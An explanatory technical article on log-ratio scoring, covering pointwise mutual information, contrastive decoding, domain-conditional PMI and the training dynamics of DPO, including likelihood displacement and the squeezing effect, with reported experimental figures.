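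*Scoring Rules*, a forecasting course text, notes that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive than the quadratic one at small probabilities, which can be good or bad depending on what one wants to reward. For the unfamiliar function names in the code-completion experiment, the rise from a tiny probability was exactly what the model needed to learn. The rise for D makes almost no difference to the text, because the teacher itself would write D only once in a thousand times.

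## Scoring tests without training: word association and contrastive decoding

Computational linguists ranked word pairs by a log-ratio long before anyone used one to train a language model, and the top of their lists was full of rare words. Ranking doesn't update a model's parameters, so this bias must come from the score itself or from the probability estimates used to compute it.

### Pointwise mutual information

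Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed pointwise mutual information (PMI) as a measure of how strongly two words go together. It compares the probability of finding the words $w$ and $c$ near each other with the probability they would have if they occurred independently:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log P(c \mid w) - \log P(c)$$

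The second form is a log-probability difference for $c$, with and without $w$ nearby.

Some words occur almost only together, as "San" and "Francisco" might in a small corpus. If they never occur apart, then $P(w,c)$, $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ all equal the same number $p$, and

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p}{p^2} = -\log p$$

The association is perfect whether the pair is common or rare, but the score rises as $p$ falls. In a corpus with a million recorded co-occurrences, a pair seen 1,000 times scores 6.91 and a pair seen once scores 13.82. For imperfect pairs, $P(w,c)$ cannot exceed the probability of the rarer word, so PMI cannot exceed minus the log-probability of the more common one. Only pairs of rare words can therefore reach the highest scores. The same kind of limit applies to positive scores in distillation.

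Small counts are a separate problem. Two words that each occur only once also score 13.82 if they happen to fall in the same sentence. Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, points out that PMI ignores the amount of evidence, because the score stays the same if every count and the size of the corpus grow tenfold. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, call the bias towards infrequent events well known. The bias also affects word vectors, which represent a word by its neighbours. Jungmaier, Kassner and Roth (2020), in *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings*, note that the highest-scoring neighbours are often extremely rare words, which need not occur near other words with a similar meaning.

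Linguists have tried several corrections:

- Context smoothing raises the count of each neighbour $c$ to a power below 1 before computing $P(c)$. This makes rare neighbours look more common and lowers their PMI.
- The discount factor, from Pantel and Lin, multiplies PMI by $\frac{n}{n+1} \cdot \frac{m}{m+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $m$ is the count of its rarer word.

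- Dirichlet smoothing adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the count of every possible pair, so a word seen once no longer seems to have a single exclusive partner.
- Damani's correction adds a margin to the expected count, large enough that chance alone would exceed it only with some small probability, such as 5%.
- Normalised PMI divides the score by $-\log P(w,c)$.

The table applies them to two pairs of words that occur only together. The corpus has a million co-occurrences and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, most of which have counts near 100.

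| Measure | Pair seen once | Pair seen 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 13.82 | 6.91 |
| Context smoothing, power 0.75 | 12.66 | 7.48 |
| Discount factor | 3.45 | 6.89 |
| Dirichlet smoothing, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 9.12 | 6.98 |
| Dirichlet smoothing, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 5.29 | 7.41 |
| Damani's correction, 5% | −0.20 | 3.23 |
| Normalised PMI | 1 | 1 |

Context smoothing reduces the gap between the rare pair's score and the common pair's by a quarter, but the rare pair still scores higher. Normalisation removes the effect of frequency on perfect pairs, but a coincidence seen once still gets the maximum score. The discount factor and Damani's correction both rank the common pair first because they account for the amount of evidence. With Dirichlet smoothing, the order depends on the smoothing constant.

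The corrections can improve agreement with human judgments, but not always. Jungmaier and colleagues compared word vectors with human ratings of word similarity and found that a well-chosen $\lambda$ improved the average correlation by roughly 10% to 16%, but too large a value lowered it by about 27% in one corpus. Damani tested a version of his correction that counts documents instead of words on eight sets of human word associations. It raised the rank correlation from 0.22 to 0.27 on the largest set and from 0.38 to 0.54 on the smallest, and left it unchanged on one other.

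Another remedy is to multiply the log-ratio by a frequency. *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020), a study of recurring chord patterns in music, multiplies it by the share of pieces that contain the pattern. Multiplying by the pair's own probability would make each score that pair's contribution to an average log-ratio, as in the KL divergence. The pair seen 1,000 times would then score 500 times as high as the pair seen once.

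### Contrastive decoding

The most likely continuation of a text, according to a language model, is often short or repetitive. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, observed that small models have this fault more than large ones and used the difference to choose what a large model writes. They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur, and score each possible next token by

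$$\log p_{\mathrm{exp}}(v) - \log p_{\mathrm{ama}}(v)$$

On Wikipedia passages, the expert's average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for the human original, so probability alone ranks the repetitive text higher. Subtracting the amateur's log-probability reverses the order, giving 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the original. Li and colleagues also note that if the amateur is the same model with the prompt hidden, the score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between prompt and continuation.

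Used alone, the contrast makes two kinds of error. The first is a false positive, an implausible token with a high ratio. In a passage that should continue with the year 1961, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the amateur gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Its score is

$$\log \frac{3 \times 10^{-9}}{8 \times 10^{-14}} = \log 37{,}500 \approx 10.5$$

"NetMessage" had the highest score of any token, although the expert and the amateur differed by only three billionths in the probability they gave it. The expert gave "1961" a probability of 0.1. For "1961" to match the score of "NetMessage", the amateur would have had to give it a probability below three in a million.

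The second error is a false negative, in which an obvious token scores low because both models give it a similarly high probability. For example, the models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both gave "orn" a probability near 0.99, so its score was only 0.0006, well below the scores of bad continuations.

The plausibility constraint corrects both. At each step the method works as follows:

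1. Find the expert's most likely token.
2. Discard every token whose probability under the expert is less than $\alpha$ times that token's probability. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1.
3. Score the remaining tokens by the contrast.
4. Extend the text with high-scoring tokens, keeping the five best partial texts.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the most likely token has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so the cutoff is at least 1 in 500,000. That is more than 600 times the probability of "NetMessage", which therefore fails wherever its probability is that low. A token with a probability of 0.1, such as "1961", always passes because the cutoff cannot exceed 0.1. If the expert's first choice has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, the combined probability of all the other tokens is below the cutoff, so none of them passes. This is why "orn" is the only candidate after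 "unic", whatever its contrast.

The constraint limits how unlikely the winning token can be, but it does not change the ranking of the tokens that pass. In the four-token example from the derivations, with the teacher as expert and the student as amateur, the cutoff is 5%. D falls below it, but C (14.9%) still wins because its log-ratio is higher than those of A (50%) and B (35%).

Li and colleagues removed the constraint from a version that used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. With the constraint in place, human judges preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws from the most probable tokens.

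The collapse also depends on searching for the highest ratio. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a milder version in which the expert's probability still counts. It is the amplification formula from the derivations, with the amateur as the starting distribution, the expert in place of the teacher, and $k = 1 + \beta$. A pure search for the highest ratio corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. At their usual setting of $\beta = 0.5$, D would reach only 0.3%. They report that the cutoff $\alpha$ made little difference when $\beta$ was below 1, which fits this account.

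None of these tests shows what a model would learn from such scores. A search can pick the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary. But if the amateur were a student learning from its own text, it would write "NetMessage" in that context about once in 12.5 trillion attempts, so that token's score would almost never affect an update. Training also changes other tokens' probabilities and, in distillation, the scores themselves. Some researchers have since used the plausibility constraint, or mutual information as a reward, in training, where they can measure these effects.

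### Separating the constraint from the contrast

The constraint removes unlikely tokens, so it could improve text even without a contrast. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using models that take both images and text. These models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, and developers have used contrastive decoding to prevent this. The amateur is the same model given a damaged input, such as a noisy image, a misleading instruction or only the least informative parts of the image.

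Bendre and colleagues had three models caption 500 photographs. They compared two contrastive methods with ordinary sampling, sampling under the constraint alone, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the photograph, with $\alpha = 0.1$ wherever the constraint applies.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
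|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding a contrast to the constraint made the captions worse on Qwen and InternVL, but on LLaVA one of the contrastive methods beat the constraint alone. Greedy decoding did best on all three models. In a separate test, the constraint made sampled answers more similar to greedy ones as $\alpha$ rose.

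They also kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar mean and spread. On LLaVA, the error rate was 51.4% when random numbers replaced the noisy-image contrast and 51.5% when they replaced the other contrast. Both rates were slightly lower than with the constraint alone. There is no obvious reason for random numbers to help, so differences of about two percentage points probably mean little. With 500 captions, the standard error of an error rate near 50% is about 2.2 points.

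Another test used 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The noisy-image contrast pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to the score of every question gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues explain that the amateur can still detect objects almost as well as the expert from the damaged input, so the subtraction cancels most of the useful information.

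These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The captioning measure covers only 80 kinds of object, and the analysis of internal layers uses one model and one benchmark. Even so, the results make any test of a plausibility constraint harder to interpret. If adding the constraint improves a method, the log-ratio may have been favouring bad tokens, or the constraint may just have removed bad tokens that ordinary sampling would also have produced.

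In text-only reasoning, the contrast does help. O'Brien and Lewis used a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters as the expert and one with 1.5 billion as the amateur. On school mathematics problems, greedy decoding solved 51.0%, and adding the contrast raised this to 57.7% at $\beta = 0.25$ and 56.8% at $\beta = 0.5$. The constraint cannot explain this gain, because it never removes the most likely token, which is the one greedy decoding picks. When the model sampled 20 solutions and took the majority answer, the contrast raised the score from 68.0% to 74.0%. The constraint alone gave no benefit when there were many samples.

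Stronger contrast sometimes lowered accuracy. At $\beta = 1$, the 65-billion-parameter expert solved only 44.6% of the problems, fewer than without contrast, although smaller experts still improved slightly. The contrast also lowered accuracy on a test of factual recall from 72.2% to 69.9%. Replacing the smaller amateur with a 7-billion-parameter one made the contrast harmful. This fits the explanation for the image results that subtracting a model that shares the needed ability removes part of the useful signal.

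### Dividing out a prior in multiple-choice questions

A log-ratio can also correct a real bias against rare wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, consider a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not one of the options. The probability it gives to "bathtub" is no longer available for "whirlpool bath", and a more common but wrong option can win. Their remedy, domain-conditional PMI, scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by

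$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\mathrm{domain}})$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{domain}}$ is a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". Ordinary PMI divides by the answer's probability without a prompt, but Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of this probability varied wildly, partly because many answers are extremely rare in web text.

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 33.2% on OpenBookQA, a science test, when it picked the most probable answer. Using the average log-probability per token raised accuracy to 43.8%, and using domain-conditional PMI raised it to 58.0%. On CommonsenseQA, domain-conditional PMI raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%. Across 16 test sets, domain-conditional PMI came first or tied for first on 62.5% with this model and on about 87% with a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

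Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing questions about cause and effect, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option and different wordings no longer competed for probability. If this competition were the main problem, plain probability should do better on the reversed questions. It did better for four of the eight models, the same for one and worse for three, including the largest. The evidence for the improvement on ordinary questions is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause.

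The same arithmetic can bring out an answer that the prompt has just made likely. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 2 model the false statement that the television writer Marc Cherry is a citizen of Bulgaria, then asked about the nationality of the creator of his show. "Bulgaria" rose from 186th place among the possible next tokens to first. Comparing the model with and without the statement would single out "Bulgaria", and the plausibility constraint would keep it because it is now the most likely token. Unlike "NetMessage", it is unlikely in only one of the two conditions being compared.

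Multiple-choice tests avoid most false positives because they offer a few preselected answers, most of them sensible. HellaSwag is an exception because GPT-2 wrote its wrong endings, which are often on topic but odd in themselves. Domain-conditional PMI divides by an ending's general probability, which removes much of the evidence that the ending is odd. It scored 53.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 57.6% for plain probability and 77.2% for average log-probability per token.

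O'Brien and Lewis got a better result on the same test with LLaMA-65B, where contrasting with $\beta = 1$ raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.0%. The models and the subtracted terms differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But their score, $2\log p_{\mathrm{exp}} - \log p_{\mathrm{ama}}$, adds the expert's own log-probability to the log ratio, and this can offset a high ratio when both models give an ending a low probability.

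## Small controlled experiments with preference pairs: which answers gain probability

Training on a log-ratio changes the probability of every answer, including those no one scored, whereas a decoder that searches for the highest log-ratio can pick an absurd token but leaves the model unchanged. Preference pairs make the effect of training easy to study, because a researcher can choose which answer to raise and which to lower, then measure what happens to all the others. In several small experiments, both answers in the pair lost probability, and some of it went to answers nobody wanted.

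### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, so it falls whenever the margin rises. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

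$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big]$$

The reference model affects only the weight in front of the brackets. That weight starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, because the model begins as a copy of the reference and the margin is zero. It then shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the margin has to reach about 29 before the weight falls to a tenth of its starting value. A very unlikely rejected answer therefore gets the same initial weight as a likely one, whereas the averaged distillation update would multiply the weight by the answer's probability.

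### The cheapest place to gain margin

The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, which is 5 for a chosen answer with a probability of 0.20 and 100 for a rejected answer with a probability of 0.01. Taking a small amount of probability from the rejected answer therefore adds 20 times as much to the margin as giving the same amount to the chosen one. Raising the chosen answer's probability all the way to 1 would add only 1.61 to the margin, while lowering the rejected answer's probability can add any amount.

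The margin can even grow while the chosen answer loses half its probability:

| | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| Rejected answer | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |
| All other answers | 0.79 | 0.8999 | |

The margin rises by 3.91, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. About 0.11 of the probability has moved to answers that nobody rated, which the loss does not include. The same shift can happen with whole responses, because the margin depends only on ratios of probabilities, not on their size, which is far smaller for whole responses.

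The example shows what the loss permits, but whether training goes that way depends on how the model's parameters connect its answers. If both answers are single tokens and every token has its own freely adjustable logit, both gradients contain the term $-p_v$ for each token $v$, as in the derivations, and these terms cancel in the difference. DPO raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen token always gains probability. For single tokens, the chosen answer's probability can fall only if the logits share parameters, as they do in every language model.

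### One prompt and two one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Other researchers had attributed this fall to limited model capacity, long answers, many training examples, or the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would occur without most of these factors.

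They used prompts that give a statement and ask whether the model agrees, so one token is enough to answer. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and averaged the largest fall in the chosen token's probability from each run.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
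|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | variants of "Yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | a variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | variants of "Yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | variants of "Yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

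The variants differ from the original token only in capitalisation or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as these variants are. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers, such as "Yes" after training with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In these examples, the catastrophic cases came from pairs in which the two answers had similar meanings.

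The tokens that gained probability had initially been unlikely. OLMo initially gave "No" a probability of 85%, which left 15% for "Yes" and all other tokens combined. The table shows the chosen token's lowest probability during training, so it may have recovered somewhat later. The effect also appeared without the round of supervised training, so that round isn't necessary to cause it.

### How "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

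Razin and colleagues trace these results to the last step of the model's computation. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $v$ has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_v$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_v, h \rangle$. If training adjusts only $h$, a DPO step moves it along $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, and each token's logit changes in proportion to

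$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

In an invented one-dimensional example, each token's unembedding is a single number measuring how strongly the token denies something: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $1 - 2 = -1$, away from denial. Each unit of margin gained lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

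| Gain in margin | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 1.1% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.1% | 86.4% |

Real training also adjusts the unembeddings, which favours the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem for one-token answers that covers both effects. It treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable parameters and assumes very small steps. The chosen token then loses more probability when its unembedding is closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two unembeddings.

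For longer answers the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity between the answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $S^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen answer, and $S^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is high when the two sums point in the same direction and the rejected answer's sum is long. Computing it takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

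Researchers tested the CHES score by training models on groups of 512 preference pairs, taken from five points in the score's ranking, from lowest to highest. The chosen answers gained log-probability in the low-scoring groups and lost more of it as the score rose, in the exact order of the ranking. Two other measures, the number of edits separating the answers and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

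The CHES score contains no probabilities. Razin and colleagues dropped the factors in their theorem that depend on the model's predictions because these were mostly positive, and the score still ranked the groups correctly. Their evidence therefore suggests that similarity between the preferred and rejected answers can cause displacement, and that the rejected answer doesn't have to be unlikely for this to happen.

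### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in a task where it would do harm. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, the model generated two answers, and a judge model marked whether each was a refusal. The researchers preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to break ties.

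Because the models usually refused, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. The models learned to comply with some requests even though both answers in the training pair were refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

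When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. They adjusted the scores for length because longer rejected answers tend to score higher. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on fewer pairs could by itself explain a smaller drop in the refusal rate, but not a rise. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many models also avoided displacement.

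These models date from 2024, and a later test found much less harm. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate only from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training prompts and from 72.3% to 70.8% on the test prompts. Their test percentages all match counts out of 65 prompts, so the test fall is probably a single prompt. Luo and colleagues trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with a small learning rate. Differences in training settings are a likely reason for the gap between the two results, so the size of the fall that Razin and colleagues found should not be taken as typical of DPO.

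### The squeezing effect

Pushing an answer down also redistributes probability in a way that doesn't depend on the meanings of the words. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Ren and the thesis supervisor, Danica Sutherland, proved it for logistic regression with several classes, where the input features stay fixed and only the output weights change. When one gradient step pushes down a single class, the theorem guarantees that this class loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining classes gains probability. The other classes tend to lose probability too, especially when the distribution is already concentrated on a few classes or when the class pushed down was unlikely.

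The four-token example from the derivations shows why. Pushing down a token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The table shows the effect of one step of size one with a score of −1 or +1:

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Push A down | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% | 0.011% |
| Push C down | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.0065% |
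| Push D down | 68.0% | 25.2% | 6.9% | 0.0023% |
| Push D up | 51.3% | 34.6% | 14.1% | 0.042% |

Pushing D down frees less than 0.01 percentage points of probability, yet A gains 8 points. Almost all of that gain comes from B and C, which were not pushed down directly. Pushing A down raises the probability of all the alternatives, but its effect on them is milder.

Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a classifier with three classes and 1,000 input features. They first trained it to predict class 0, then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained.

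Ren and Sutherland also looked for squeezing in language models, using Pythia (2023) and Qwen1.5 (2024) models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs, first on the chosen answers alone and then with DPO. For 500 of the pairs, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen answer, the rejected answer, rephrasings of both, and several unrelated texts. All of these probabilities fell during DPO.

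To find out where the probability had gone, they measured the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. The summed log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen in supervised training. This shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, but not that the same tokens kept gaining, because the top choice can change between measurements. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and concentrated predictions make repeated phrases more common.

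They then tested the role of the rejected answer's low probability by raising it. Before DPO, they gave one copy of the model supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected answers, instead of only the chosen ones as usual. This made the model slightly worse at first, and ChatGPT as judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, that figure was 69%. With Claude 3 as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. Other answers also lost probability more slowly, as the squeezing account predicts. But the intervention also added training data, so it changed more than the rejected answers' probability.

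*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, finds a similar problem with "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model. DPO's weight should shrink on such pairs because the loss is already small, but it often doesn't shrink enough. In the worked example above, cutting the rejected answer's probability to a hundredth of its value would lower the weight only from 0.50β to 0.40β.

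### The sign of the update

Probability spreads out when an unlikely token gets a positive score and concentrates on the likeliest token when the score is negative. In the last two rows of the table, a positive score on D quadruples its probability, but only to 0.04%, while A loses almost 9 percentage points, mostly to B and C. When D gets a negative score, A gains 8 points. The squeezing effect comes from negative scores, so it doesn't conflict with the complaint that log-ratios favour unlikely tokens, which concerns positive ones.

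Low-low tokens can have scores of either sign, so a developer can't tell from a large absolute log-ratio which alternatives will gain probability. Two training sets with the same number of low-low tokens could push a model in opposite directions.

DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. Where both answers continue from the same text, these pushes cancel on the logits of all tokens except the chosen and rejected ones, as in the case of freely adjustable logits. After the answers diverge, their contexts differ, so each later token of the rejected answer gets a downward push with no upward push in the same context to offset it, and squeezing can occur there. Shared parameters spread the effect to other contexts.

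For this reason squeezing doesn't explain the one-word experiments. The chosen token in those experiments was the most likely alternative to the rejected one, with an initial probability between 65% and 99%, so according to the theorem it should have gained probability. It lost probability because training also moved the hidden embeddings, which the theorem holds fixed. Squeezing favours outputs that were already likely, while the geometry of the embeddings can favour an unlikely token with the opposite meaning. These are different mechanisms, although Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as names for the same phenomenon.

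### Limiting the margin and protecting the chosen answer

Researchers have changed the DPO loss in several ways to prevent displacement:

- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues (2024), sets a target for the margin and minimises $\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$.
- A supervised term adds $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, times a weight, to the DPO loss.
- DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Smaug*, subtracts $\lambda$ times any fall in the chosen answer's log-probability from the margin.
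- DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ below 1.

The example in which the chosen answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 shows how much protection each one gives:

| Loss | Setting | Does the example lower the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | any $\beta$ | yes |
| IPO | $\beta = 0.1$, target margin 5 | yes |
| IPO | $\beta = 1$, target margin 0.5 | no |
| DPO with a supervised term | $\beta = 0.1$, weight above 0.25 | no |
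| DPO-Positive | $\lambda = 50$ | no |
| DPO-Shift | $f = 0.95$ | yes |

IPO stops the margin from growing without limit, but it doesn't control which answers gain probability. For a single pair, its gradient points in the same direction as DPO's until the margin reaches the target, so the model passes through the same states but stops earlier. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO in the one-word experiments, which fits this account.

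The bidirectional feedback loss (ICLR 2025) addresses the factor $1/p$ more directly. It is meant to lower a rejected answer's probability less strongly as that answer becomes unlikely. This removes the incentive to keep lowering an answer the model would almost never give, but it doesn't determine which answers gain the probability it loses.

There is better evidence for protecting the chosen answer. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term kept the refusal rate from falling, although filtering the pairs raised the rate further. The term might be less effective than better data because, when both answers in a pair are refusals, it keeps up the probability of one while DPO still lowers the probability of the other, which is nearly the same.

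Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that reducing $f$, the weight on the rejected answer, raises the chosen answer's probability but makes the model worse at telling the two answers apart. The reduction helps the chosen answer when the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities overlap, as they did for 71.4% of the pairs in a test set. But it slowed the growth of the margin between the answers for 81.7% of pairs.

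They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with different values of $f$ and scored the models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which a model grades the answers out of 10:

| Fixed factor $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

No fixed factor beat DPO on Qwen, though raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. The differences near $f = 1$ are small and don't follow a clear order. The factor affected the probability of chosen answers much more than it affected measured quality. With $f = 0.95$, Llama's perplexity on the chosen test answers was 4.5, versus 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the typical token of a chosen answer was about a quarter as likely after DPO as it was with $f = 0.95$.

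When Yang and colleagues raised $f$ to 1.05, so that the rejected answer counted 5% more than the chosen one, Llama soon produced unreadable text. This is the most direct evidence here that the balance between the two pushes matters. With $f$ above 1, lowering both log-ratios by the same amount raises the adjusted margin, so the loss rewards a model for making both answers less likely.

### Sharpness-aware training

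Luo and colleagues kept the loss unchanged but optimised it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update in two stages. It first moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours parameters around which the loss changes little. The version for DPO moves only the output layer in the first stage, which adds about 2–3% to the training time.

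Their analysis uses the same fixed-feature setting as the squeezing theorem. It follows the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts all probability on one class. When training pushes a class down, the residual grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and this growth causes the squeezing. A sharpness correction with the right sign slows growth most in those directions. The most likely alternative then gains less probability, and under some further conditions the suppressed class loses less.

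On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of the chosen answers and kept the model's most confident answers from gaining probability. The effect on quality was smaller. With $\rho = 10^{-4}$, Pythia's win rate against the supervised model rose from 70.5% to 72.3% on dialogue and from 84.2% to 89.6% on summaries. Its win rates against the chosen answers in the data rose by 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively. At the neighbouring values $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, four of the eight win rates were below those of plain DPO, so the benefit depends on tuning $\rho$.

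In the refusal test with Gemma, adding the correction to DPO gave a refusal rate of 81.4% on the training prompts, slightly above the original 80.5%. Filtering out half the pairs by CHES score gave 84.6%, and doing both gave 93.2%. The combination did better than either method alone, which suggests that they address partly different causes.

### Removing one half of the update

If negative updates cause squeezing, leaving them out should reduce it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* by removing one half of the DPO update during part of training. They also question how widely the squeezing theorem applies, because it describes a single negative update, whereas DPO takes many steps and pairs each negative update with a positive one.

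They first generated answers with the fully trained model. Then, at earlier points in training, they measured whether the positive and negative halves of the update each made those answers more likely. For each half, they took the inner product of its gradient and the gradient for raising the answers' probability. A positive value means that this half moves the model towards where it ends up.

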